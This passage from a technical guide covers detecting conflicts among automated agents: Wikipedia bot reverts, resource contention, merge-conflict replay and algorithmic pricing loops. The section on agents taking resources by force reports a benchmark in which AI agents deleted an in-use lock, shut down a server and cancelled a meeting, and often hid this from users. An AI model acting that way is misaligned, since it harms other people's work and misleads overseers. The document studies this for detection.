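Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Bots averaged 24 such reverts on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. The bot counts are high mainly because bots edit so much. On English Wikipedia, reverts between bots made up 0.2% of edits, compared with 7.9% for reverts between humans. Tsvetkova and colleagues noted that the higher count didn't mean bots were in conflict more than people.

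Their argument relied more on how the reverts unfolded. The preprint, *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), defines three measures for a pair of editors *i* and *j* that reverted each other *r_i* and *r_j* times:

- Latency is the average of log₁₀ of the seconds between successive reverts.
- Imbalance is |*r_i* − *r_j*| / (*r_i* + *r_j*), which is 0 if both reverted equally often and 1 if only one did.
- Reciprocity is the number of times the reverting editor changed from one revert to the next, divided by the greatest possible number, *r_i* + *r_j* − 1.

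Saver made two reverts and Scaler made one, so their imbalance is 1/3. The agents took turns reverting, so their reciprocity is 1. The reverts were 1,200 seconds apart, so their latency is about 3.1.

Bots on Wikipedia reverted each other much more slowly, typically about a month apart, whereas reverts between humans clustered at gaps of two minutes, a day and a year. On English Wikipedia, among pairs with any reverts, each member had reverted the other in 46% of bot pairs, compared with 9% of human pairs. Tsvetkova and colleagues interpreted these patterns as fights that could last for years and that nobody had coordinated the bots to avoid. They traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between language editions, and they believed the conflict had ended after 2013, when a central database called Wikidata took over those links.

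### The reanalysis

Geiger and Halfaker used seven language editions of Wikipedia and extended the period to the end of 2016. They found 561,936 reverts between bots on articles. The median time to revert was 62 days, ranging from 13 days on the Japanese edition to 138 on the English one. In 93.9% of cases, the revert was the only one between those two bots on that page, so the reverted bot never reverted back.

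Nearly half of the pairs in one study had reciprocated, while only about 6% of the reverts in the other were answered, mainly because the studies counted different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues pooled each pair's interactions across pages, while Geiger and Halfaker counted each page separately. If one bot reverts another on a page about Estonia and the other reverts it on a page about Niels Bohr two years later, the pair has reciprocated, but there was no exchange on either page. Two bots that each make hundreds of thousands of edits will do this sooner or later. An operator should therefore count reciprocation per object, as in step 6.

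Geiger and Halfaker still couldn't tell from the numbers alone what the bots were doing, so they read individual cases. When they recognised a type of routine work, they wrote a pattern to match the short summaries that bots leave with their edits. They checked a random sample of the matches, set that type aside and returned to the remaining reverts. After writing more than 60 patterns, they had classified all but a small share of the reverts.

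Maintenance of redirects and of links between language editions made up 95.8% of the reverts. A redirect is a page that forwards readers from an alternative title to the article. One bot, Addbot, reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots over twenty days in March 2013. It had approval to remove links that Wikidata had made redundant, and nobody raised a major objection.

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflicts. This cautious upper limit counts every revert that they had identified as a fight, that had "revert" in its summary, or that they couldn't classify. Their best estimate is about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts. It counts only the reverts in these groups that were part of a repeated exchange on one page and happened within 180 days of the edit they undid. In one sentence, they write that they excluded reverts made in under 180 days. That must be a slip,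 because their table is labelled the other way and they argue that long delays suggest there was no conflict.

The same table shows that speed and repetition alone are weak signs of conflict. Requiring more than one revert per pair and page cuts the 561,936 reverts to 33,832. Adding the 180-day limit only lowers this to 30,642, and most of those are still routine upkeep. A rule that flagged them all would have had a precision of at most about 10%, even if every unclassified revert were a real conflict. Separating conflicts from routine upkeep depended mostly on the edit summaries.

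The 0.5% figure may not apply to other settings, or even to Wikipedia before 2011. Reverts between bots on English Wikipedia articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, so Wikidata's arrival added many harmless reverts that the original study did not cover. Geiger and Halfaker were also long-standing contributors to Wikipedia, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it. That gave them the knowledge to interpret the edits and possibly some sympathy for the bots' developers. But they published their code and samples, and the cases they describe in detail are convincing.

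Newcomb and Mangane, two student researchers, later reached a similar conclusion from small samples of edits involving four bots. They found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. But they counted only reverts made within 24 hours, so they would probably have missed slow conflicts.

The original authors don't seem to have published a direct reply. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues come closest in their 2024 review, *Human-machine social systems*. Citing Geiger and Halfaker, they accept that back-and-forth reverts between bots rarely indicate direct conflict and mostly reflect routine maintenance or disputes between the bots' owners. Yasseri's handbook chapter, from later that year, is closer to the original reading. It describes pairs of bots reverting each other for years without detection and doesn't cite the reanalysis. Geiger and Halfaker did find one such pair, so the disagreement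 is about how common these conflicts are.

### Three pairs of bots

Journalists had cited Xqbot and DarknessBot as an example of bots at war. In February 2009, a human editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around a dash. Within five hours, Xqbot updated an old redirect to point to the new title. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again, which returned it to its earlier state and so counted as a revert of Xqbot's edit. Both bots were running the same code for the same task, so each would have made the other's edit if they had swapped places.

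Mathbot and FrescoBot really were in conflict. Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the title. FrescoBot shortened such links wherever it found them. It edited Mathbot's lists every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts, before anyone noticed. The bots' developers didn't really disagree about the links, and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem once someone raised it.

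AnomieBOT and CyberBot II reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference. AnomieBOT repaired the references and CyberBot II broke them again, which led to 41 reverts in four days on one page. The developers agreed completely about what the bots should do. CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

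| Pair | What was going on | Time to revert | Rule based on speed | Rule based on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xqbot and DarknessBot | Routine upkeep | Seven months | No alarm, correctly | False alarm if a single answer is enough |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Real conflict | Up to a day for Mathbot, a month or two for FrescoBot | Misses FrescoBot's half of the exchange | Alarm, if the log covers enough months |
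| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | Bug in one bot | A few hours on the worst page | Alarm | Alarm |

The speed of reverts is a poor guide to conflict because it depends mostly on how often the agents run. FrescoBot ran so rarely that a one-month log would contain only one or two of the 41 reverts. A rule that looks for bursts can also flag reverts that aren't part of a conflict. When editors renamed the article on Japan and the United States, bots updating the rest of its redirects made 24 other reverts within minutes.

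Repeated reverts are more informative, but agents that work together can also produce them. When an administrator locks a Wikipedia page against editing, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it when the lock expires, usually after 7 or 30 days. On a page that administrators lock often, this can look like a revert war that lasts for years.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Mathbot and FrescoBot needed a change to one bot's rules, while CyberBot II needed a repair. In another case, editors renamed a category of video games. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the pages but forgot to update the redirect that RussBot followed, so the two bots moved the pages back and forth until RussBot's developer noticed.

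Edit summaries can also mislead, because they record only what the developer meant the bot to do. While CyberBot II was deleting references, its summaries still described the edits as rescuing them.

It makes sense for the shop to sort pairs by the number of reciprocated reverts on each object and to use time to revert as a clue rather than a cut-off. Someone should then read a few exchanges from the top of the list and check whether anything outside the two agents changed between the original action and the revert, as the article's title did for Xqbot and DarknessBot. For Scaler and Saver, if the number of visitors hardly changed between 09:00 and 10:00 while the agents raised and lowered the count twice, they were responding to each other. The operator can set aside pairs it has explained as routine, as Geiger and Halfaker did, but it should still recheck a sample now and then in case a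 bug makes the routine work harmful.

### Reverts between AI agents

Most bots on Wikipedia followed simple fixed rules, whereas an agent built on a language model may notice that its change is gone and decide how to respond. Researchers have begun to document how such agents undo and replace each other's work, but no study seems to have counted reverts among deployed agents on a scale close to Wikipedia's. *CoAgent* cites an audit of over 200 multi-agent traces that attributes more than a third of failures to misalignment between agents. That category includes agents acting on the same resource unaware of each other, but it is too broad to show how often agents revert each other's changes.

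Some incidents wouldn't show up in a search for reverts. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a sub-agent that replaced two files in a shared directory with a differently organised version, which the main agent had to reconcile with the rest. Another sub-agent replaced the system's copy of Git, the version-control program, so later checks in the same run used the altered copy. In both cases the system had never been in the resulting state before, so its hash would match no earlier state. Counting how many of an agent's lines survive would catch the replaced files.

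An agent may also respond to interference by restricting others. *Relic* (2026) describes how the model GPT-5.6 Sol saw unexpected changes in shared code, suspected its subagents and gave its research advisors read-only instructions. A log might then show no reverts only because one agent had told the others not to write.

The best measurements come from Mediratta and colleagues, who assembled 155 pairs of coding requests that touch the same code. One request in each pair came from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of coding tasks. The researchers wrote the other request for 27 pairs and had a language model generate it for the rest. In some runs, two agents took turns in one workspace, each given only its own request. The incoming agent overwrote the other's work in 23% of handoffs when the requests called for incompatible edits to the same code, compared with 5% when the requests were complementary.

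In runs with an overwrite, the agent that went first met its requirement 37% of the time, compared with 73% in runs without one. The other agent did about equally well in both kinds of run. Harder pairs of requests may explain part of this gap, but the gap still suggests that overwrites among these agents set back a task, unlike most reverts among Wikipedia's bots. The researchers chose requests that would collide, so the 23% isn't an estimate for ordinary software teams.

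A search for exact matches would miss many of these reversals. Mediratta and colleagues also counted redos, in which an agent brings back work that the other had replaced. The agents used Git's commands for restoring earlier versions in 31% of redos when they could see the edit history, and in 7% when they couldn't. In the rest, they presumably wrote the lines again, perhaps alongside other edits, so the whole file may not have returned to an earlier state. Operators of coding agents should therefore search by line from the start.

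Showing agents the history also made them undo more of each other's changes. Overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of handoffs, and the share of four-turn runs with a redo rose from 15% to 39%. In the transcripts, agents that saw another agent had made an edit often compared it with their own instructions and replaced it as a failed attempt, which may explain the increase. Without the history, they sometimes took the same code for existing behaviour and built on it. An operator who tries to end a revert cycle by showing each agent the other's edits could therefore make it worse.

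## Finding agents that compete for the same resource

The traces that competition leaves in a log depend on how the resource behaves when two agents try to use it at once. A lock makes the second agent wait, a used-up quota causes its request to be rejected, a busy processor slows both agents, and an ordinary file keeps only the last write. *ClashBench* sorts its test cases into five categories based on such differences, and the same categories work well for searching logs. The examples below continue with the invented shop.

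| Category | How the resource behaves | Example from the invented shop | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock or lease | Makes the second agent wait until the holder lets go | Report needs the database lock while Backup has it | Waits and time-outs |
| Name collision | Rejects a second user of one path, port or name | Report and Backup both try to create a folder named "export" | "Already exists" or "already in use" errors |
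| Quota exhaustion | Refuses requests once a fixed pool is empty | Price-A and Price-B share a daily allowance of price lookups | Refusals that start when total use reaches the limit |
| Elastic capacity | Serves everyone, but more slowly | Backup's copying slows the pages | Longer run times and no errors |
| Passive overwrite | Accepts the latest write without complaint | Scaler and Saver both save the same settings file | Successful writes made from an outdated version |

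Passive overwrites are easy to miss because every action succeeds. If the log has version numbers, the operator can flag each write by an agent that had last read an older version than the one it replaced. Without version numbers, the operator may still be able to use the file system. On Unix-like systems every file has an identifying number, so a path whose number changes while another program still has the old file open is worth checking. In one *ClashBench* case, a program was recording audio into a file when an agent mistook the file for a stale placeholder and put a new one at the same path. The recorder kept writing to the old file, which no longer had a filename.

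### Who waits for whom

A wait-for graph has a point for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. On an ordinary night in the shop, the graph has one arrow, from Report to Backup, which lasts from 00:01 until Report's request times out at 00:31. Backup isn't waiting for anything, so it will finish and release the lock. The shop can prevent the timeout by starting Report later.

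Now suppose Report locks the folder of finished reports while it works, and Backup needs to lock the same folder to copy it.

| Time | Event | Arrows in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Backup locks the database | None |
| 00:01 | Report locks the folder | None |
| 00:02 | Report asks for the database lock | Report → Backup |
| 00:10 | Backup asks for the folder lock | Report → Backup, Backup → Report |
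| 00:32 | Report times out and releases the folder | None |

From 00:10 the arrows form a cycle, which means the agents are deadlocked. Each is waiting for the other, and neither can continue until one is forced to release its lock. Here the time limit forces this, but if Report restarts immediately, the agents may deadlock again. The usual fix is to make both agents take the locks in the same order, database first.

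Many database systems look for such cycles among their own locks and cancel one of the requests. But in this example, one lock belongs to the database and the other to the file system, so neither system has both arrows, and the cycle may show up only in the operator's merged log. That log needs to include the time of every request, grant and release. The software that finds loops of reverts can then find these cycles too.

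A cycle indicates a deadlock only if all its arrows exist at the same moment. If Report waits for Backup at midnight and Backup waits for Report at noon, a graph of the whole day contains a cycle, but no deadlock occurred. Even when the arrows exist at the same moment, a cycle may not be a deadlock if the agents draw on a pool. An agent that needs one of five database connections can continue as soon as any of the five holders finishes, even if another holder is waiting for that agent. To find contention without deadlock, it makes sense to add up the minutes each agent spent waiting for each other agent and start with the largest totals.

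### Refusals and repeated requests

A refusal shows which agent was turned away, but not which agents used up the shared resource. Suppose Price-A and Price-B share 1,000 price lookups a day, and the supplier starts refusing Price-B at noon. The operator has to add up each agent's lookups since midnight. If Price-A made 900 of them, Price-B would have had 900 left had Price-A not been running. If Price-B made 900 itself, it caused most of the shortage.

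The number of refusals is a poor measure of harm. In Anthropic's job-queue run, only about one request in 20,500 succeeded, but a single program that sends 30 requests per second makes 108,000 an hour. If the agents' programs had sent one request a minute instead, the total would have been 1,800 times smaller, and the system might have accepted just as many jobs. Anthropic doesn't give the queue's capacity, so we can't tell how many jobs the repeated requests prevented. An operator should count each unbroken series of refusals as one wait, running from the first request until the agent succeeds or gives up.

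Anthropic attributes the flood to conformity, the tendency of agents that run on the same model to make the same choice in the same situation. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". An operator who runs many copies of one model should therefore expect refusals to arrive in bursts. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined their model is to cooperate.

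A repeated command is weak evidence that agents are competing for a resource unless the log also shows a refused request. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured coding agents in isolated containers. In 28 of 33 tasks with one model and 108 of 111 with another, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and one agent did so 56 times. Repetition is normal for these agents, so a search that counted every repeated command as competition for a resource would flag nearly all of them.

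### Slowdowns that look like results

Competition for elastic capacity can change what an agent concludes as well as how long it takes. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that try to make programs run faster, each working in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running tools. If a sandbox requests ten processor cores and receives six because other sandboxes are busy, the agent may attribute the delay to its own latest edit and discard a good idea. Li and colleagues found that sharing resources, rather than reserving them, lowered some benchmark scores and raised others, so an operator who looks only for bad results will miss the cases where sharing raised the score.

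Their remedy was to delay each tool call until the machine had room for it. An agent can't distinguish this delay from a slow reply by its language model. The remedy cut the error in the scores on one benchmark by a factor of 19, which is good evidence that contention had caused most of it. They also propose a check that any operator can copy, which compares the times and results of the same tool call run once with guaranteed resources and once in the shared environment.

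A resource can slow down because agents are competing for a different one. In *Causal Inference for Quantifying Noisy Neighbor Effects in Multi-Tenant Cloud Environments*, Schiavo, Milanezi and colleagues (2026) put four steady workloads on one server and added a fifth that deliberately overloaded it in different ways. Overloading the network cut the processor use of the processor-heavy workload by 36%, slightly more than overloading the processor itself did (33%). When every kind of stress was applied at once, the disk-heavy workload lost 68% of its throughput, even though each workload had a quota.

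Averages can understate a slowdown. When the fifth workload overloaded the disk, median disk speed fell by 32%, but the 95th-percentile speed fell by about 65%, from 285 to 98 megabytes per second. For agents, *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) recommends checking disk writes and the time the processor spends waiting for the disk when processor and memory use don't explain a slowdown.

### Matching a slowdown to a suspect

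Google faced this problem on a large scale long before AI agents. Its machines each ran dozens of unrelated programs, and some slowed others by competing for parts of the processor that no quota covered. *CPI2* (Zhang, Tune et al., 2013) describes the system Google built to find the programs responsible. The system measures cycles per instruction, the average number of processor cycles a program takes to execute each instruction, which rises when something interferes with the program.

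The system samples each program for ten seconds every minute and compares it with copies of the same program on other machines. A reading more than two standard deviations above the average counts as abnormal, and three such readings within five minutes make the program a victim. The system then gives every other program on the machine a score for the previous ten minutes or so:

- Divide the suspect's processor use in each minute by its total, so that its shares *u* add up to 1.
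- In each minute when the victim's reading *c* is above the abnormal threshold *t*, add *u* × (1 − *t*/*c*).
- In each minute when *c* is below *t*, add *u* × (*c*/*t* − 1), which is negative.

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the suspect was busy at the same times the victim was slow. Zhang and colleagues found that 0.35 worked well as the minimum score for naming a culprit.

The invented shop can apply the formula to page speed, with 2 seconds as the threshold and each agent's activity in place of processor use:

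| Minute | Page time (seconds) | Backup's share | Report's share | Scaler's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.5** | **−0.1** | **0.5** |

The score rules out Report, which worked steadily throughout. But Backup and Scaler tie, even though Scaler didn't cause the slowdown. It acted in minute 4 because the pages were already slow. Agents whose job is to respond to problems will often look like the cause by this measure. Checking the order of events helps tell them apart from the real cause, since the slowdown began before Scaler did anything.

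To check the system's accuracy, Google's engineers throttled the top suspect for five minutes in about 400 cases and watched whether the victim recovered. The system was right about 70% of the time for production programs and did worse for the less uniform programs that engineers were testing. In one early case, five suspects scored between 0.39 and 0.46. An administrator stopped the top one, a video-processing task, and the victim then recovered. In another case, the rules allowed throttling only the suspect ranked last of nine, and the first attempt barely helped.

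Interference was about as common on quiet machines as on busy ones, so an operator can't save effort by searching only the busy ones. Some slowdowns were not caused by interference. One web service kept swinging between about 3 and 10 cycles per instruction because of its own normal pattern of work, and no suspect scored above 0.07.

### After CPI2

Machines became more crowded after 2013, and the method ran into problems. *PANDA* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to records that Google published from 2019, when a machine might run 50 to 100 programs at once. When a machine had at least one victim, 43% of the time it had several, and any two of those victims pointed to different culprits in 69% of cases. The measurements were also noisy. Two copies of one program on the same machine should have had nearly equal readings, but the spread of the differences between them was still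 59% of the spread for copies on different machines at different times.

Unlike the 2013 method, *PANDA* averages the slowdown over all the important programs on a machine and scores each suspect on its record across every machine and day, not just the last hour or two on one machine. Zhou and colleagues tested it on programs that Google's experts knew slowed others down. On a machine with 30 suspects, *PANDA* would rank a true culprit about sixth on average, while the 2013 method would rank it about fourteenth, barely better than chance. Most of the gain disappeared when they limited *PANDA* to the history of a single machine, so the improvement comes mainly from pooling the data. *PANDA* also always identifies the same culprit for every victim on a machine, but it does so by design, so this isn't evidence of accuracy.

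Pooling should suit an agent like Backup, which does much the same thing every night, but it suits coding agents less well. When Zheng and colleagues gave one agent the same task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and wrote a different solution each time. The slowest run might look as though a competing agent had slowed it down. The agents' bursts of memory and processor use lasted only a second or two, and sampling ten seconds per minute would entirely miss about four in five two-second bursts.

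Operators of such agents would do better to record the start, end and resource use of every tool call, and to compare runs of the same test suite rather than different tasks. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* controls the comparison further by recording the language model's outputs and replaying them, so that every run makes the same tool calls and any difference in speed must come from something other than the choice of calls.

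Even a careful match is still only a correlation. Before Schiavo and colleagues switched on their noisy workload, a statistical test of timing found about 20 supposedly causal links between the workloads. It found 35 with every kind of stress on.

### Agents that take the resource by force

Some agents don't wait when a resource they need is in use. *ClashBench* puts an agent in a container where an ordinary program is already doing useful work and holding a resource the agent needs. The agent has enough access to inspect, change or stop that program, and no human has to approve its commands. The benchmark has 268 cases covering 55 types of resource. Most concern computers, while 20 concern daily life, such as meeting rooms, family calendars and restaurant bookings. The study tested 17 models in three coding tools (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode), using 30 combinations of model and tool.

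In 44.5% of runs with no special instructions, the agent completed its task while the existing task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code.

| Category | Agent interfered deliberately | Agent succeeded and existing task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Name collision | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Passive overwrite | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Lock or lease | 52.5% | 54.5% |
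| Quota exhaustion | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Elastic capacity | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| All cases | 57.1% | 44.5% |

Agents interfered least when competing for elastic capacity, presumably because they could often still finish, only more slowly. The figures for locks show that an existing task can also fail without being deliberately attacked. Some agents rationalized interfering. One found that another process held Git's lock file, proposed to "clear" it and try again, and deleted the lock while it was in use. Telling agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced takeovers only to 38.2%.

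The agents often didn't tell the user about the interference. The study audited the final answers in runs where an agent had deliberately interfered and taken the resource, and 31.9% of those answers mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. This figure pools runs with and without extra instructions. One agent, asked to train a model, shut down a server that was using the graphics processor and told the user only that training was running. Another cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get the room, then reported the new booking as a success.

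Ranking agents by time spent waiting would put the aggressor in a takeover near the bottom, because it meets one refusal, removes the obstacle and carries on. It is better to check what each agent did in the few minutes after a refusal. If it stopped a process, deleted a lock or cancelled a booking that belonged to someone else, and then got what it had asked for, a person should look at the case. The evidence has to come from the operating system or the booking service, not from the agent's report. The victim's log entries may simply stop, so the operator should also look for regular tasks that stopped without finishing.

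The 44.5% takeover rate comes from a benchmark that the study calls a stress test, and it doesn't estimate how often takeovers happen in practice. Every run started with a conflict, because the benchmark's builders kept a case only after confirming that the two tasks clashed. If one real task in a thousand ran into an occupied resource, and agents behaved as they did in the benchmark, takeovers would occur in fewer than one task in two thousand. The existing task was also an ordinary program, which couldn't negotiate or retaliate as a second agent might.

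### Replaying merges

Code is a contested object too, but coding agents usually work on separate copies, so their changes collide only when somebody combines them. An operator doesn't have to wait for that. Git can try out a merge in advance, which turns every pair of unfinished changes into a test for conflict. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, did this with pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a project. For each pair of requests that were open at the same time, they took four steps:

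1. Fetch the latest code from both requests.
2. Find the most recent version of the project from which both descend.
3. Have Git combine the two sets of changes in memory, without touching anyone's files.
4. Record whether the merge worked and, if not, which files clashed and how.

The sample has one pair of requests from each of 747 projects, because ten very busy projects would otherwise have supplied 91% of the pairs. Git could replay the merges for 716 of these pairs. When both requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, 119 of 601 pairs conflicted (19.8%), compared with 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%).

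That gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that mixing products causes more conflicts. Only 122 of the 2,807 projects in the data had requests from different products open at once. These projects may be busier or less organised than the rest, and the study didn't adjust for this. The requests also date from December 2024 to July 2025, when the agents were much weaker than they are now.

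Among the conflicted files, 57.6% had competing edits to the same passage. In another 26.8%, one request had changed the file and the other had deleted it, and in 15.1% both had created a file with the same name but different contents. An operator might start with the deletions, because one agent's work there depends on a file that the other treated as unnecessary.

In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) instead tested whether an agent's request still fits the project it was written for. They simulated merging 107,026 requests into their target branches, and 29,609 (27.67%) conflicted. The work a request conflicted with could have been a person's or an agent's. More importantly, they included only unmerged requests, because Git doesn't preserve conflicts that someone has already resolved. Requests with conflicts are probably more likely to stay unmerged, so the rate for all requests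 should be lower. The 29,609 conflicting requests are only about 3% of the 932,791 in the original collection, but that figure leaves out conflicts fixed before merging.

In their data, larger requests conflicted more often. The conflict rate was 10% for requests that changed about 2 lines and nearly 30% for those that changed about 25, then levelled off at about a third. Rates also ranged from about 15% for GitHub's Copilot to about 32% for Codex. An operator should compare requests of similar size before concluding from its own logs that one agent is more prone to conflict.

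A low conflict rate can simply mean that agents rarely worked on the same files. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their requests mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. The operator should therefore also report how many pairs of requests touched the same files.

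Counting those pairs also saves computing time. Twenty open requests form 190 pairs, but nearly all textual clashes involve a file that both requests changed, so the operator can skip most pairs with no file in common. The operator then has to decide which clashes matter, because two open requests may be alternative attempts at one task, of which the owner always meant to keep only one. Xu and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the rates leave out deeper problems, but they could be too high as estimates of hidden conflict if they include such alternatives.

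The less obvious conflicts appear only after a clean merge. Suppose one coding agent changes the invented shop's database so that stored prices include tax, and another, working in a different file, writes a sales summary that adds tax to the stored price. Git merges the two changes without reporting a conflict and the program runs, but the summary counts the tax twice. To catch this, the operator has to build the merged version and run both agents' tests on it, and at least one of those tests has to check the total.

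## Finding agents that undercut each other

Price-A and Price-B leave no reverts or refusals in the log, so an operator has to compare each new price with the price the other agent was asking at that moment. If the two prices are related in the same way each time, one agent is probably using a fixed rule to set its price from the other's.

### Estimating a reaction rule

A reaction rule describes how one agent's price depends on another's. It specifies which agent follows which, how long the follower waits, and what fraction of the other's price it charges. Suppose the two agents in the invented shop sell an item at 100, and each now cuts its price to 1% below the other's instead of a cent below.

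| Time | Agent | New price | Other agent's price | Delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Price-B | 99.00 | 100.00 | – | 0.99 |
| 12:05 | Price-A | 98.01 | 99.00 | 5 minutes | 0.99 |
| 12:10 | Price-B | 97.03 | 98.01 | 5 minutes | 0.99 |
| 12:15 | Price-A | 96.06 | 97.03 | 5 minutes | 0.99 |

The operator can estimate the rule in four steps:

1. Merge the price changes on both listings into one list, in order of time.
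2. For each change, look up the other agent's latest price and when it set that price.
3. Divide the new price by the other agent's price, and note the delay.
4. Take the median ratio and delay for each agent, and check how widely the individual values vary.

Dividing by the agent's own previous price would give the wrong rule. Price-A drops 2%, from 98.01 to 96.06, although it always sets its price 1% below Price-B's. It also makes sense to try subtracting one agent's price from the other's, because an agent that always cuts by one cent produces a constant difference and a ratio that changes as the price falls, while a percentage rule does the opposite.

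A steady ratio doesn't prove that one agent is reacting to the other, since both might be following a third seller or passing on the same supplier's prices. It helps to check how often one agent changes its price when the other hasn't. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals* describes a 2026 working paper by Eunsun Kim, who recorded the prices of 216 products at large online retailers about every two hours. Amazon raised its price in roughly 10% of cases when there was no rival's increase to respond to, and in more than 30% of cases shortly after a rival had raised its price for the same product.

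After adjusting for differences between products, retailers and dates, a gap of 13 to 16 percentage points remained. Kim could usually tell which retailer changed its price first, because in over 91% of the two-hour periods with a price change, only one retailer had changed its price. But a supplier's price rise that reached several retailers within hours could still explain part of the gap. The same problem affects more general methods for inferring influence from timing.

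### Screening a whole marketplace

A thousand sellers form 499,500 pairs, so a marketplace needs a first filter that takes less computation than comparing every pair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), Chen, Mislove and Wilson compared each seller's prices with only three target prices for a product: the lowest, the second-lowest and Amazon's own. They excluded the seller's own offer from the targets so that a seller who always had the lowest price wouldn't be compared with itself.

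Chen and colleagues flagged a seller if it had changed its price at least 20 times and its price had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with a target price, meaning the two tended to rise and fall together. Among the sellers of 1,641 popular products, this rule flagged 543, which was 2.4% of all sellers but 38% of those with at least 20 changes on some product. Lowering the minimum to 10 changes raised the count to 918. Chen and colleagues had no list of sellers who actually used pricing software, so the precision and recall of both versions are unknown.

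The filter is still a reasonable way to choose which sellers to examine. It can't replace the reaction rule, because a correlation doesn't show which seller is reacting to the other, and it is equally high whether a seller undercuts its target, matches it or charges 20% more.

Operators who collect prices from public pages also need to watch for false price changes. When Chen and colleagues checked a few products every minute, 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one, and old prices sometimes reappeared briefly. This was probably because Amazon's servers could take up to 15 minutes to all show a new price. A marketplace that uses its internal records avoids this problem.

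### Multiplying two rules

Multiplying the two agents' ratios shows whether their prices will rise or fall. In the shop, the product is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the price falls by about 2% each round, in which each agent moves once. Prices rise if the product is above 1, which can happen even when one seller always undercuts the other.

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, the second price being 1.270589 times the first. Eisen, quoted in Druett (2011), worked out that a seller called profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook would then set its price to 1.270589 times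 profnath's new one.

The product of the two rules is about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27% a day. Ten rounds multiply a price by 10.78, which takes $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, which closely matches the calculation. A copy that started at $35.54 would have needed about eight weeks to reach that peak, so the sellers may have gone a long time without checking their prices.

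Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and charged more so that it could buy profnath's copy if an order came in. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raised the price of profnath's copy to over $18 million, which defeated the purpose of undercutting. An alarm only for falling prices would have missed this, so an operator should calculate the product for every pair of agents that react to each other and set both upper and lower limits on prices.

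### From steady cuts to a sawtooth

Suppose the shop's owner has set a floor of 80 for both agents. After *n* cuts of 1%, the price is 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which is 80.16 after 22 cuts. The 23rd cut would take it to 79.36, so Price-B stops at 80. With a cut every five minutes, the price reaches the floor in less than two hours.

If Price-A then matches the 80, neither agent has any reason to change its price again. An alarm that counts price cuts would stop firing just when the shop earns least on each sale. The operator should also look for listings that stay at their price floor.

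Now suppose that Price-A goes back to 100 whenever it can no longer undercut:

| Time | Agent | New price | Ratio to the other agent's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:45 | Price-A | 80.16 | 0.99 |
| 13:50 | Price-B | 80.00 | 0.998 |
| 13:55 | Price-A | 100.00 | 1.25 |
| 14:00 | Price-B | 99.00 | 0.99 |
| 14:05 | Price-A | 98.01 | 0.99 |

At 14:00 Price-B raises its price by nearly a quarter while still following the same rule of pricing 1% below its competitor. Prices then start falling again, and the cycle repeats every two hours, forming a sawtooth pattern on a chart.

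Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle. Sellers undercut each other in many small steps until one suddenly raises its price and the others follow. In the standard theory, the timing of the rise is partly random because each seller would rather wait for another to go first, but Price-A's fixed rule removes that waiting.

### Detecting the cycles

Holt, Igami and Scheidegger (2021), in *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, compared ten detection methods on petrol prices from Western Australia, New South Wales and Germany. They subtracted the wholesale price from each station's retail price, so that changes in cost wouldn't look like cycles, and split the results by quarter. Student assistants labelled nearly 70,000 station-quarters by eye as cycling, maybe cycling or not cycling. In New South Wales and Germany, three students labelled each one, and it counted as cycling only if all three agreed.

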